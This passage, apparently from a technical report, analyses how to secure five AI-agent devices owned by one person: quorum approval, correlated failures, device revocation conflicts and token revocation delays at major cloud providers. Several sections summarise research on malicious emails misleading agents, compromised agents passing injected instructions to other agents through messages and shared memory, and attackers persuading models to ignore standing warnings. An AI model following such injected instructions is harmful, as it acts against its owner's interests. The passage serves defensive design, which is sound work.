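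10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

If there is also a 1% chance that something compromises all five devices at once, such as a malicious update to the agent's software, the chance that an attacker gets three or more becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012, or about 1.1%. That is almost ten times as high as before, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

A quorum also has to be available when the owner needs it. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that each device is unreachable 20% of the time, again independently, because it is switched off, offline or out of battery.

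| Devices required | Attacker gets enough, independent causes only | Attacker gets enough, with a 1% shared cause | Lost devices that block the quorum | Quorum unavailable at a given moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 23.4% | 5 | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 4 | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 3 | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 2 | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 1 | 67% |

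A 3-of-5 quorum can still act when two devices are unavailable, but not when three are. If a thief has the laptop, the phone's battery is dead and the cloud machine is down, the tablet and home server cannot enrol a replacement. The owner can keep an extra key share on paper in a safe, although that share could also be stolen.

Once there is a shared cause of failure, requiring four devices instead of three adds little security, but the quorum would be unavailable to the owner about a quarter of the time. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) proves more generally that if a shared cause leads enough signers to approve the same wrong act, the chance of a wrong approval is at least the chance of that cause, and adding more copies of the same signer cannot lower it.

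### When the devices fail together

The 1% was an assumption and may be too low for AI agents, since one malicious email can reach every device that reads the mailbox. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model can fail at the same time on the same input, which undermines the reason for having several agents.

Agents can also mislead one another. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) reviews research in which a compromised agent copied malicious instructions into its messages to other agents, which then did the same. The effects could last if the instructions reached an agent's memory. In an experiment in *INFA-Guard* (2026), a group of agents still failed after the researchers repaired the ones that started the attack. By then, agents that were originally sound had picked up the harmful information and were spreading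 it. The owner faces the same problem if the laptop's agent writes to notes that the phone's agent reads, because revoking the laptop's authority does not remove malicious instructions already in the notes.

Malicious instructions that spread between devices affect the quorum calculation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the usual guarantees for systems that tolerate faulty members assume a fixed number of them. With spreading instructions, that number can rise from one to three while the owner is still investigating the first device.

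Some evidence on how strongly agents' mistakes coincide comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), in which ten copies of one model made forecasts in a shared market. Their errors overlapped so much that the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent on its own. The correlation between errors was about 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for different models. With a correlation of 0.40, ten agents would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

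Forecasting errors are only a rough guide to how agents respond to malicious text. But suppose compromises were as correlated as those errors, the correlation came entirely from causes that hit all five devices, and each device still had a 5% chance of being compromised. An attacker would then get a 3-of-5 quorum about 3.5% of the time if the devices ran the same model, and about 2.1% if they ran different ones. He and Yu caution that correlation between pairs does not determine how often many signers fail together, so other kinds of shared cause could give quite different results.

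### Making a shared failure less likely

The easiest remedy is to keep untrusted text away from the devices that approve important actions. If the tablet never opens the owner's mail, a malicious email can reach its agent only through something another device passes on. The tablet can then no longer answer the owner's questions about mail. Calendar invitations also contain text from strangers, so the tablet's calendar access still carries some risk.

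A warning in the agent's standing instructions also helps somewhat. *Mind Viruses* (2026) tested instructions that ask an agent to pass them on to other agents. A general warning against such instructions led agents to refuse several variants, and some of Anthropic's Claude models seemed to behave as if they always had the warning. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might persuade a model to ignore its standing instructions, including the warning.

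Running different models on different devices reduces the overlap but leaves a good deal of it, as the forecasting figures suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models agree with one another more than with the correct answers, especially if they come from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that counting providers can overstate how different the models are. An owner would have to test the chosen models on the same harmful inputs to see how often they fail together. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes choosing members for each quorum that differ in model and role. Using several models means configuring, updating and paying for more than one agent program, which may be reasonable for a company but is a lot to ask of a household.

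Human approval brings in someone who can notice that a request makes no sense. The owner should see the request on a device other than the one making it. Malware on a phone used for approval could show one request and approve another, so the owner should approve the most serious acts on separate hardware with its own screen. Approval causes delay, since requests must wait while the owner is asleep, and people who receive many prompts tend to approve them without reading. Both are reasons to reserve prompts for rare acts.

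A signer that runs no language model is harder to mislead with text. It could be a short program that approves a payment only if the payee is on a list and the amount is below a limit, or approves a new role only if the role is no broader than a fixed maximum. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), a design for managing investments with AI agents, recommends a similar mix of language models and fixed calculations to reduce shared errors. The underlying reason, according to He and Yu, is that counting approvals can never guarantee that an act is valid unless the system also has evidence from outside the vote, such as a fixed check.

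The rule-checking signer must have a veto, because three misled agents can outvote it if it has only one vote in a 3-of-5 quorum. One way to provide the veto is to require signatures from the checker and any two of the four agents for each act. If the checker has its own 5% chance of compromise and the 1% shared cause affects only the agents, this rule lowers the attacker's chance of success from 1.1% to about 0.12%, roughly the same as with five independent devices.

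This benefit depends on keeping the checker separate. If it runs on the home server beside an agent, malware on the server can take over both, so it needs its own small machine or a secure chip that enforces the rules itself. The checker will also refuse some legitimate requests because its rules are fixed, and the owner has to update them by a route that the agents cannot use. Every important act now needs the checker, so if it fails, that alone blocks enrolment until the owner repairs it or restores its key from a backup.

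## Deciding which devices may revoke others

Enrolling a device can wait until three others agree, but an owner who has lost a laptop wants to revoke it at once. Letting any device revoke any other would allow this, but it would also give a thief with the laptop 20 minutes to revoke the other four devices before the owner notices the theft at 10:20. The phone could then no longer revoke the laptop. If only the phone could revoke devices, no other device could revoke a stolen phone.

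### Why the system cannot tell the owner from the thief

*Application of Public Ledgers to Revocation in Distributed Access Control* (Bui and Aura, 2016) gives the example of David, who has a group of devices in which any device can add or remove another. He buys a new phone, adds it using the old one, and sells the old one to his friend Erik. Erik extracts the old phone's secret keys from its memory and tries to revoke the new phone, which would help him take over David's devices and data. Erik fails only because David remembered to revoke the old phone in time.

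Both phones have the same role, and each request has a valid signature. Erik's request is wrong because he bought the old phone, but no message records the sale. If David had lost the new phone and used the old one to revoke it, the system would have received the same request. Bui and Aura therefore call the access system "necessarily agnostic" about which device should win. They aim only for every service to have the same record of which device won.

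The problem is harder if there is no agreed order of events. *ERA* (Dougal, 2026) discusses the "duelling admins" problem, in which two administrators with equal powers revoke each other, and neither has seen the other's revocation when signing. They may have signed minutes apart. The problem arises in systems without a central server, where every device keeps its own copy of the membership record and can change it while offline. The copies have to match once the devices reconnect, so every device must resolve the conflict by the same rule.

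### How a revoked device can backdate its reply

In such a system, each change to the record is a signed event that includes the fingerprints of the latest events its sender had seen. These references link the events into a graph. In the graph below, the phone and laptop are both administrators, and the last event they have in common added the tablet.

```
               e1: phone adds tablet
                /                \
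e2: phone revokes laptop     e3: laptop revokes phone
```

Neither e2 nor e3 refers to the other, and two different sequences of events could have produced this graph:

- The owner signs e2 on the phone at 10:21, just as the thief signs e3 on the laptop. Neither device has received the other's event.
- The owner signs e2 at 10:21 and the laptop receives it at 10:22. The thief signs e3 at 10:23 but leaves out the reference to e2, so it looks as if the laptop had not yet heard of its own revocation. This is backdating.

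A sender needs an event's fingerprint to refer to it, so it cannot refer to an event that does not exist yet. But it can leave out an event it has received. A clock time inside e3 cannot be trusted, because the thief writes it. The tablet receiving e2 first is also weak evidence that e3 was backdated, because a slow connection could have delayed an honest e3. Dougal concludes that any rule that guarantees the phone wins against a backdated reply also guarantees it wins an honest duel, where the laptop may deserve to win. Only information from outside the graph can distinguish the two cases.

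Some backdating leaves a trace. If the laptop had already signed a calendar change that referred to e2, the backdated e3 would sit on a separate branch from that change, whereas an honest device normally adds each event after its last one. However, a device restored from a backup can forget its recent events and create such a branch by accident. Dougal, who works for a company that develops software based on Matrix, a messaging network, considers it impractical to exclude such devices permanently, given the experience of running Matrix. Other devices may also disagree about which event the sender backdated.

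Backdated everyday changes are easier to deal with. In *Towards System-Oriented Formal Verification of Local-First Access Control*, Jacob, Stuber and Hartenstein (2026) argue that a revocation must cancel the revoked device's concurrent events (those that neither precede nor follow it in the graph) as well as its later ones. Otherwise, a thief could escape the revocation by not referencing it in his new events. Kuessner and colleagues apply the same principle to a stolen tablet: the other devices discard any change that the revoking device had not yet seen, including honest changes made at that moment.

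This principle cannot settle a duel, because e2 and e3 cancel each other. Jacob and colleagues also show that a further revocation can restore cancelled work. Suppose the phone revokes the laptop, which cancels a calendar change the laptop made at the same time. The home server has seen the calendar change but not the phone's revocation, and it revokes the phone. This cancels the phone's revocation of the laptop, so the calendar change becomes valid again.

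### Rules for choosing a winner

When the phone revokes a stolen laptop, the thief can use the laptop to revoke the phone. Cancelling both revocations would let him undo the laptop's removal, and upholding both would let him remove the phone as well. A designer can instead choose a rule that upholds only one of them.

In the version of **seniority** Dougal examines, which the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann discussed in a 2025 talk, the founding device has rank 1 and every other device ranks one place below the device that admitted it. If two devices revoke each other, the higher-ranked one wins. If the owner founded the group on the phone, the phone beats the stolen laptop whatever the thief does. If the owner founded it on the laptop, the thief always wins, because he can answer any revocation with a backdated one.

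Seniority also cannot enforce a device's removal of its own administrator role. Suppose the owner uses the laptop to remove the laptop's administrator role before a trip. A thief who later takes the laptop can backdate a revocation of the phone so that it appears concurrent with the role's removal. Both events come from the laptop, so seniority cannot order them, and the tie-break depends on data the thief controls.

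**Time or fingerprint.** The event with the earlier time or the lower fingerprint could win, which doesn't permanently favour one device. But the thief can put any time he likes on his revocation. He can also keep changing an unimportant detail in it to get new fingerprints. Fingerprints are effectively random, so the lowest of n attempts is below the phone's with probability n/(n + 1). With 99 attempts, which take a laptop a fraction of a second, he has a 99% chance of winning. If the owner's software does the same, the two devices can keep overturning each other's revocations.

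Administrators could vote on which revocation they saw first, and the majority would decide. Dougal objects that an existing administrator can invent new ones and backdate their enrolment until it controls a majority. Weighting votes by computing power, as Bitcoin does, favours whoever has the most of it. Dougal's objection is weaker for the five devices because enrolment already requires three of them, so the laptop cannot add voters by itself. But voting takes time, and a device that is offline cannot take part.

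Bui and Aura propose a shared log, run by an outside company, that numbers every change in order. Revoking a device takes four steps.

1. The administrator's device signs the revocation. It includes the number of the latest log entry it knows and attaches certificates that show its right to revoke.
2. The operator checks that the sender is still an administrator and knows the latest entry about the device it wants to revoke. If either check fails, the operator refuses the request.
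3. The operator returns a signed receipt, gives the revocation the next number and adds it to the log.
4. Independent auditors check that old entries stay unchanged and that the numbers only increase. If the operator ignores a valid revocation, the sender can submit it through an auditor.

If the phone's revocation gets number 41, the operator refuses the laptop's reply because the laptop is no longer an administrator. Backdating fails because it doesn't matter which events the thief claims to have seen. The computing load is also manageable. In Bui and Aura's prototype, an eight-core server checked about 9,400 certificate chains per second, each 50 certificates long. Bui and Aura advise against using Bitcoin as the log, partly because its users have to wait about an hour to be sure of a transaction.

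The log still gives an advantage to whoever revokes first. Bui and Aura acknowledge that a compromised administrator who acts fast can revoke the others and take over the group. The operator can also slightly reorder entries before numbering them, which could decide which of two nearly simultaneous revocations takes effect.

Keybase's *Downgrade Leases* describes a related method in an encrypted messaging service. Before revoking another device, a device asks Keybase's server for a "lease" that covers the revocation. Until the lease ends, any action by the device due for removal is invalid. However, a thief who requested a lease first could presumably use it to revoke the owner's devices.

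**A trusted arbiter.** Dougal's own proposal lets devices keep working without waiting for a log. An arbiter, which both administrators must trust, periodically publishes a signed list of the latest events it has received. Each list closes a period called an epoch. Every device applies the events from closed epochs first, so an event that arrives later cannot go ahead of them, whatever it refers to.

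Suppose the arbiter receives the phone's revocation at 10:21 and closes the period at 10:22. The thief's backdated reply arrives at 10:23 and falls into the next period, after the laptop has lost its authority. If the arbiter had waited until 10:30, both revocations would have fallen into the same period, and the devices would need another rule to order them. Dougal suggests that the arbiter could close a period when it receives a revocation, which would leave the thief less time to reply.

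A dishonest arbiter can delay the phone's revocation until the thief's revocation has gone through. It can also rewrite the order of events by signing two conflicting lists. Anyone who holds both lists can use the signatures as evidence, and the group can then switch to the next arbiter on an agreed list. Switching may also change the order of past events, because the new arbiter may have put them in different periods. Encrypting the events makes it harder for the arbiter to favour one side, unless it is working with somebody in the group.

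If the arbiter is absent, the devices can still exchange events and the closed periods stay settled, but events can still be backdated to any time since the last closing. Dougal warns that people's own devices are usually too unreliable to serve as arbiter. The home server, one of the five devices, would also be a poor choice because an intruder there could decide which revocation came first.

| Rule | Who can exploit it | Main condition for using it |
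|---|---|---|
| Seniority | A thief with the most senior device | The senior device must stay secure |
| Time or fingerprint | Any administrator willing to alter an event | Every administrator must be honest |
| Majority vote | An administrator who can enrol voters alone | Enrolment must need several devices |
| Ordered log | Whoever sends first, or an operator who changes the order | Devices must be able to reach the log |
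| Trusted arbiter | Whoever sends first, or a dishonest arbiter | The arbiter must close periods promptly |

The log and the arbiter are the best defences against backdating, but they don't help if the thief revokes the phone at 10:05, because his revocation really is the earlier one and an honest operator will record it that way.

### How Matrix and Keyhive settle these conflicts

Matrix consists of independent servers that each keep a copy of a chat room's record. According to Dougal, it resolves conflicts by ordering events using their data, such as times or fingerprints, so a malicious administrator may be able to influence the result. Version 12 of the room rules adds a creator role above the administrators. The first event in a room names one or more creators, and nobody, including a creator, can take the role away, so two creators cannot revoke each other.

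This would be risky for the five devices. If the phone had created the group, a thief who took it would have a role that the owner could never withdraw. The owner would have to start a new group and move the other four devices into it. In Kuessner and colleagues' design, no device can revoke the founder either. Only the device that granted a permission, or one further up the chain, can revoke it, so a device cannot retaliate against the one that admitted it.

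Dougal also doubts that voting among servers would make Matrix much more reliable. In 213,490 rooms with at least three privileged users, those users were mostly on the same server. The five devices are better suited to a vote because each can hold its own key, although a power cut or internet failure at home could still take several of them offline.

Keyhive, from the research lab Ink & Switch, is closer to the five-device case. The lab's *Keyhive* describes a person as a group whose members are that person's devices, so someone can share a document with the person without listing each phone and laptop. (The section "Replacing shared secrets and readmitting a device" covers its encryption.) *Welcome to the Keyhive* asks what should happen if a document's only two administrators revoke each other, but leaves the answer to a later post. The lab has released the code as an early preview, without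 a security audit, and warns against using it in production.

Jacob and colleagues note that Matrix and Keyhive both rely on informal specifications and unverified reference software. A recent Matrix update fixed an algorithm that violated one of the system's security guarantees. The researchers used software to prove properties of their own simplified algorithms, but those algorithms avoid mutual revocation. Builders therefore have no proven rule from this work for handling two devices that revoke each other.

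### Suspension by one device, removal by three

Suspension can be reversed, so it matters less who wins when administrators try to remove each other. Bui and Aura suggest giving each suspension an end time, so that nobody has to be online to reverse it. They also let one administrator suspend all the others and take sole control while investigating, in case an intruder adds new keys faster than anyone can revoke them. A compromised administrator could misuse this power, but they consider that no worse than the existing power to revoke everyone.

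The following rule gives no device sole control. The rule and its analysis are the author's own, and neither has been tested on real devices.

- Any device may suspend any other for one hour, but may not suspend the same device again for 24 hours.
- Services refuse requests from a suspended device, and it cannot enrol devices or change roles. It can still suspend others and vote on removals.
- Permanent removal needs votes from three of the five devices. The owner confirms each vote on the device that casts it.
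- A removal also ends every suspension that the removed device imposed.

The issuer measures the hour and counts a vote only if the device is still a member when the vote arrives, so a thief cannot use a removed laptop to cast a backdated vote. To stop an intruder on the issuer from forging votes, the services can require three separate signatures or one threshold signature before they accept a removal.

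If the phone and laptop suspend each other, both suspensions take effect regardless of their order. The thief gains nothing by backdating his suspension, because he could have suspended the phone openly. Removals also rarely conflict, because any two groups of three devices out of five share at least one device. Opposing votes can therefore remove both the phone and the laptop only if some device votes for both removals.

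#### A thief who moves first

At 10:05 the thief uses the laptop to suspend the other four devices until 11:05. The phone loses access to mail and calendar, the home server can no longer back up files, and the cloud machine stops sorting receipts. But the suspension triggers an alert on the phone. If the owner sees it at once, they can use the phone to suspend the laptop at 10:06, even though the phone is still suspended. Assuming each change reaches the services immediately, the thief has then had six minutes of access to them.

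The owner votes on the phone, goes home, and votes on the tablet and home server by 10:40. The third vote removes the laptop and ends the suspensions it issued, so the other four devices can work again after a 35-minute interruption. The thief would have done better not to suspend them. The owner would then have noticed the theft at 10:20 and suspended the laptop at 10:21, giving the thief 21 minutes before the suspension.

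This outcome depends on letting suspended devices vote. If they couldn't, all five devices would be suspended and unable to vote between 10:06 and 11:05, and the laptop would remain a member for at least that long. Requiring a majority of only the unsuspended devices would be even worse, because the laptop would be the only one between 10:05 and 10:06 and could remove all the others.

The rule works less well if the owner is travelling with only the phone. The laptop's suspension ends at 11:06, the phone cannot renew it until the next day, and the owner has only one vote. Suspensions of 12 hours would give the owner more time, but the thief could also lock the other devices out for 12 hours. The owner could log in from the phone to cast the home server's and cloud machine's votes, but this would defeat the purpose of the quorum, since anyone who took the phone would then have three votes.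 A safer option is to leave a backup voting key with someone the owner trusts.

#### Two colluding devices

Suppose an attacker controls both the laptop and the cloud machine. His two votes are not enough to remove the phone or to enrol a machine that would give him a third vote. He can suspend each of the other devices for two hours, one from the laptop and one from the cloud machine. The phone, tablet and home server can suspend both of his devices for three hours, one from each.

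To remove the laptop and cloud machine, the owner needs votes from all three remaining devices. The last section assumed that each device is unreachable 20% of the time, independently of the others. The owner can then reach all three at a given moment with probability 0.8³, or 51%. If only the laptop is compromised, the owner can use any three of the other four devices, which raises the chance to 82%.

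| Devices the attacker controls | Longest he can suspend each other device in a day | Can he remove others? | Chance that the owner can reach three safe devices at a given moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | No | 82% |
| 2 | 2 hours | No | 51% |
| 3 | No limit, because he can remove it | Yes | 0% |

If the issuer keeps each vote open for a day, the owner can collect the votes as the devices come back online. But if the tablet is broken, only two devices can vote, and neither can remove the other. The owner then needs the backup key or another way to prove their identity to the issuer.

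Removing both compromised devices leaves only three, so a quorum of three would need all of them. The owner should enrol replacements soon. Lowering the quorum to two of three would make it easier to reach, but an attacker would then need only two devices to take control.

The owner can reduce the harm from malicious suspensions by limiting which devices may impose them. The cloud machine has little reason to suspend other devices, and if it could not, the two colluding devices could suspend each of the others for only one hour a day. Requiring a PIN for suspensions and votes would stop the thief in the café unless he had also learned the PIN. It would also stop an agent misled by a malicious email, if the agent cannot enter the PIN itself. It would not stop malware that records the PIN as the owner types it.

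## Getting a revocation to every service: expiry, lookup and notification

When the owner suspends the laptop from the phone at 10:21, the issuer changes its record at once. The mail, file, calendar and payment services have no copy of that record, and each goes on accepting the laptop until the change reaches it. The exposure window, which opened at 10:00, therefore has three parts:

- The owner takes 20 minutes to notice the theft.
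- The owner takes one minute to decide, because a single device can suspend another. If the services acted only on a permanent removal, this part could last until 10:40, when the owner is home and casts the third vote.
- The change takes some time, d, to reach the slowest service.

The window is 20 + 1 + d minutes, where d is how long the slowest service takes to refuse the laptop. If three services refuse it within ten seconds and the fourth takes an hour, d is 60, because the thief can use the fourth service for that hour.

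The delay arises because many access tokens are self-contained. The service checks the issuer's signature and reads the permissions and expiry time from the token, without contacting the issuer. The issuer cannot invalidate the signature on a token that is already on the laptop, so API Evangelist (2026), a site about programming interfaces, describes revocation as giving the service more recent information than the token contains.

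### What the standard revocation request does

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013; RFC 7009) defines a standard request for revoking a token. The request is meant for programs that no longer need a token, for example after the user logs out, and not as a defence against theft. A program may revoke only its own tokens, so the phone cannot use it to revoke the laptop's tokens. The owner needs a separate function at the issuer that revokes everything in the laptop's record.

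A success code in reply to a revocation request means either that the issuer has revoked the token or that the token was already invalid, so a request with a mistyped token also succeeds. If the issuer replies that it is unavailable, the program must assume that the token still exists and try again later. Issuers must support revoking refresh tokens, but support for revoking access tokens is only recommended. If an issuer doesn't support the latter, revoking the laptop's refresh token leaves its current access token working.

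The request also goes only to the issuer, so a service that checks self-contained tokens itself does not receive it. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), by ERNW, a security company that tested Microsoft's sign-in system, reports that a stolen access token may still work for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the account and revokes its refresh tokens. For the laptop, that would make the window 111 minutes.

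### Waiting for the token to expire

The simplest way to shorten d is to issue access tokens that expire quickly.

1. The laptop sends its refresh token to the issuer and receives an access token that lasts five minutes.
2. The laptop attaches the access token to each request, and the service checks the signature and expiry time.
3. When the token expires, the laptop asks for another. From 10:21, the issuer refuses.

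A thief who renews the token just before 10:21 keeps access until the new token expires, which happens by 10:26 with five-minute tokens and by 11:21 with one-hour tokens.

Shorter lifetimes mean more renewals. Five devices that each use four services would make up to 240 renewals an hour with five-minute tokens, compared with 20 with one-hour tokens. That load is trivial for a household but not for a large provider. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks". Subramanian and Sengupta suggest five minutes for agents if they can complete their transactions quickly.

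If the issuer is down, no device can renew its token. The stolen laptop loses access within five minutes, even if nobody has revoked it, but so do the phone and the other three devices. One-hour tokens would let them keep working through a short outage. Expiry is the only one of these methods that works without a message reaching the service, so it is a good backup for the others.

### Asking the issuer about each token

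A service can instead ask the issuer whether a token is still good. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, also known as RFC 7662, set out the exchange:

1. The laptop sends the service a request with its token.
2. The service sends the token to the issuer over an encrypted connection and proves its own identity. Without that proof, an attacker could submit guesses until one turned out to be a valid token.
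3. The issuer checks whether the token has expired, whether anyone has revoked it, and whether it is valid at this service. It replies that the token is active, often adding its permissions and expiry time, or that it is inactive, without giving a reason.
4. The service accepts or refuses the laptop's request.

If the service looks up the token on every request, it refuses the laptop's first request after 10:21. An agent that makes four calls a second then requires 14,400 lookups an hour. A service that remembers each answer for a minute needs only 60 lookups an hour, but it may accept the laptop's requests until 10:22. Richer's standard forbids a service to keep an answer past the token's expiry time, and it allows highly sensitive services to keep none.

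According to ERNW, Microsoft does not offer this lookup in Entra because an extra exchange for every call would cost too much at its scale. Subramanian and Sengupta consider the added delay acceptable in most cases. Both judgments are reasonable, since a short lookup adds little delay to an agent that spends several seconds choosing an action, but a provider has to pay for billions of lookups.

When the issuer is down, a service can rely on its cached answers for a minute. After that, it must either reject all requests (fail closed), which stops all five devices, or accept them without checking for revocation (fail open), which lets the thief continue. Failing open also gives the thief a reason to take the issuer offline.

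### Publishing a list

The issuer can also publish the status of every credential at once, in what is known as a status list.

1. The issuer gives each credential a number and publishes a signed file with one bit per credential, 0 for valid and 1 for revoked.
2. Each service downloads the file at regular intervals, for example every five minutes.
3. When a request arrives, the service reads the credential's number from the token and checks that bit in its own copy of the file.

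A list of 100,000 credentials takes up 12.5 kilobytes, and a service downloads it 12 times an hour however many requests the service receives. The issuer does not learn which device is using which service, as it would if services looked up each credential. If the issuer updates the list immediately, the laptop loses access by 10:26. If the issuer updates it only every five minutes, the two delays add up and the laptop loses access by 10:31.

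During an outage, a service can keep using its last copy of the list. An attacker who blocks the download can therefore keep an old list in use, so the list needs an expiry time, and the service needs a rule for what to do after it expires.

ERNW notes that a proposed standard for lists of revoked OAuth tokens expired without adoption. Subramanian and Sengupta mention Bitstring Status List, a format from the web standards body W3C that an agent's wallet would check before signing. A thief who controls a stolen laptop may be able to bypass that check, so the service has to check the list itself.

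#### Accumulators

A cryptographic accumulator reduces the whole set of valid credentials to one number. Subramanian and Sengupta propose it as an alternative to short-lived tokens and lookups: the issuer publishes the number, and each credential includes a witness, a value that proves the credential is in the set. One common type works like this, with tiny numbers:

1. The issuer assigns the prime numbers 3, 5 and 7 to the phone, laptop and tablet. Their product is 105. The issuer calculates 2¹⁰⁵, divides it by 143 and publishes the remainder, 109.
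2. For the phone's witness, the issuer leaves out the phone's own prime. 2³⁵ leaves the remainder 98.
3. The service raises the phone's witness to the phone's prime. 98³ leaves the remainder 109, which matches the published number, so the phone is valid.
4. To revoke the laptop, the issuer leaves out the 5 and publishes the remainder of 2²¹, which is 57. The laptop's witness still leads to 109, so the service refuses it.

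The phone's old witness also leads to 109, so the phone needs a new one, 128, because 128³ leaves the remainder 57 when divided by 143. Every remaining device therefore needs a new witness after each revocation, and a device that was offline cannot use the service until it gets one. Real systems replace 143 with a number hundreds of digits long whose factors are secret, so the thief cannot calculate a new witness for the laptop.

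The delay is the same as for a list, since it depends on how often the service fetches the published number. That number is the same size for a million devices as for five. But Subramanian and Sengupta acknowledge that the cryptography is complex to manage, so a list is better for five devices.

### Sending an event to each service

The Shared Signals Framework, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets the issuer notify services of security events, so they don't have to wait for a credential to expire or check its status. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines events about changes in a user's access.

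1. Each service subscribes to the issuer's events.
2. At 10:21 the issuer sends every subscriber a signed message about the revocation.
3. The laptop sends a request with a token that has not expired. The service finds the matching event and refuses the request, with an error that tells the laptop to get a new token.
4. The laptop returns to the issuer, which refuses to renew the token or asks the owner to sign in again.

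Notification takes one message per service for each revocation and can work within seconds. But if the issuer is down or the message gets lost, the service keeps accepting the revoked laptop, because receiving no message normally means that no device has been revoked. The issuer should resend each event until the service acknowledges it, and the tokens still need a short lifetime. Even an acknowledged event may not take effect (see "Testing whether a revocation has taken effect").

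The table compares the methods for one device that makes four calls a second to one service, assuming the event arrives within 30 seconds.

| Method | Latest time the service accepts the laptop | Exposure window | Messages to or from the issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | 11:21 | 81 minutes | 1 renewal an hour |
| Five-minute token | 10:26 | 26 minutes | 12 renewals an hour |
| Lookup for every request | 10:21 | 21 minutes | 14,400 lookups an hour |
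| Lookup, with answers kept for one minute | 10:22 | 22 minutes | 60 lookups an hour |
| List or accumulator, fetched every five minutes | 10:26 | 26 minutes | 12 downloads an hour |
| Event | 10:21:30 | 21.5 minutes | 1 event per revocation |

### How Microsoft's events work in practice

Microsoft's continuous access evaluation (CAE) uses CAEP events to signal services such as Exchange and SharePoint to stop accepting a user's tokens. It covers only some Microsoft services. ERNW obtained readable tokens for 740 of them and found signs of CAE support in 33 (about 4.5%). It found none in Azure's storage and key storage services. Other companies cannot connect their services to CAE directly because Microsoft has no public interface for doing so.

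Even at a service that supports CAE, each program chooses whether to request a token that events can revoke. A thief with a copied refresh token can therefore request an ordinary access token at 10:20 and may be able to use it until 11:50. ERNW concludes that CAE is effective against theft only if the refresh token is also bound to the device.

Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) can also lengthen the time a revoked device keeps access. Microsoft allows CAE tokens to last up to 28 hours because it relies on events to end access, so a laptop could keep access until its token expires if the revocation event is lost. In ERNW's tests, only seven of the 33 services issued such long tokens. An administrator can restore the usual lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes by setting a sign-in frequency.

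For the five devices, the greatest drawback of Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) is that its events apply to a user rather than a particular device. Microsoft lists five events: someone deletes or disables the account, changes its password, turns on multifactor authentication or revokes all its refresh tokens, or Microsoft's software rates the user as high risk. If the owner revokes all refresh tokens to stop the laptop, the other four devices need a new sign-in too.

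Other proposals also act on a whole user or account rather than a single device. Parecki's draft *Global Token Revocation* (2026) defines a standard request that would let a security tool revoke all of a user's tokens at an issuer. South describes OpenID Provider Commands, which let an issuer tell a service to end a particular account's session. A designer who controls both the sender and the receiver of an event can put the device's name in it. Otherwise, one workaround is to give the agent on each device its own account with access to the shared mail and files. At Microsoft these must be full accounts, because CAE does not cover guests.

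Disabling the owner's whole account by mistake is slow to undo. After an administrator enables it again, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the change, and Exchange takes 35 to 40, according to Microsoft.

### Delays at large providers

Microsoft says events may take up to 15 minutes to take effect. ERNW measured the delay by repeating a request every ten seconds until the service refused it. SharePoint and Teams mostly took 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes, even after a password reset. Rules about network location took effect immediately. ERNW ran each test only three times, so these figures are typical delays, not a guaranteed maximum.

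On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, a deleted credential keeps working for about four seconds, according to Agavriloae's *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency*. AWS shows the deletion at once but still accepts the credential until the change has spread through its systems. A program that makes four calls a second could make 16 calls in that time. Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* explains that an attacker with the right permissions could also use the delay to detect the change and reverse it. This is another reason to deny the laptop permission to create credentials or restore its own access.

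Google's API keys, which let programs use services such as Maps and the Gemini models, take much longer to stop working. The security company Aikido created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until it had received no valid replies for several minutes. According to Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes*, the median delay in ten trials was about 16 minutes and the longest was 23. Google tells users in its console that a deleted key "can no longer be used to make API requests". According to CyberInsider, Google replied that the delay is a known property of the system and not a security flaw.

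| Provider and credential | Delay after revocation | Window for the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, deleted credential | About 4 seconds | 21 minutes |
| Microsoft, SharePoint and Teams | Mostly 10–40 seconds | Under 22 minutes |
| Microsoft, Exchange | Up to 5 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Microsoft, documented limit for events | Up to 15 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Google, deleted API key | Up to 23 minutes | 44 minutes |
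| Microsoft, ordinary access token | Up to 90 minutes | 111 minutes |

An owner who uses all three providers has to plan for the one that takes longest to revoke a key, and should keep watching for requests from the laptop until that time has passed. Google's logs make this difficult. Aikido found that Google logs requests made with any deleted key under a single "unknown" label, so the owner cannot tell which key someone is using.

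AWS says that it can usually keep authorising requests even when a region cannot reach the central endpoint for managing permissions. This keeps the owner's other devices working during the fault, but the region would presumably keep accepting a key that the owner had just deleted.

### Limiting the number of operations

South calls revocation a "largely unsolved" problem for agents that pass authority to one another. The hardest case is a token that its holder can copy with narrower permissions and pass on without contacting the issuer. If the owner then revokes the first agent, no clear mechanism extends the revocation to the copies. The section "Deciding which delegated permissions end with the device" covers these chains. South expects event standards to help, but also recommends limiting how many operations a credential allows, which caps the possible damage if a revocation arrives late.

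Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, develops this idea by comparing it to the problem of cache coherence in computer hardware. Each processor in a computer keeps local copies of the data it often uses. When one processor changes the data, the other copies are out of date, and the hardware needs rules to stop the processors from relying on them. A token is also a copy, of a permission as it stood when the issuer granted it, and a revocation makes that copy out of date.

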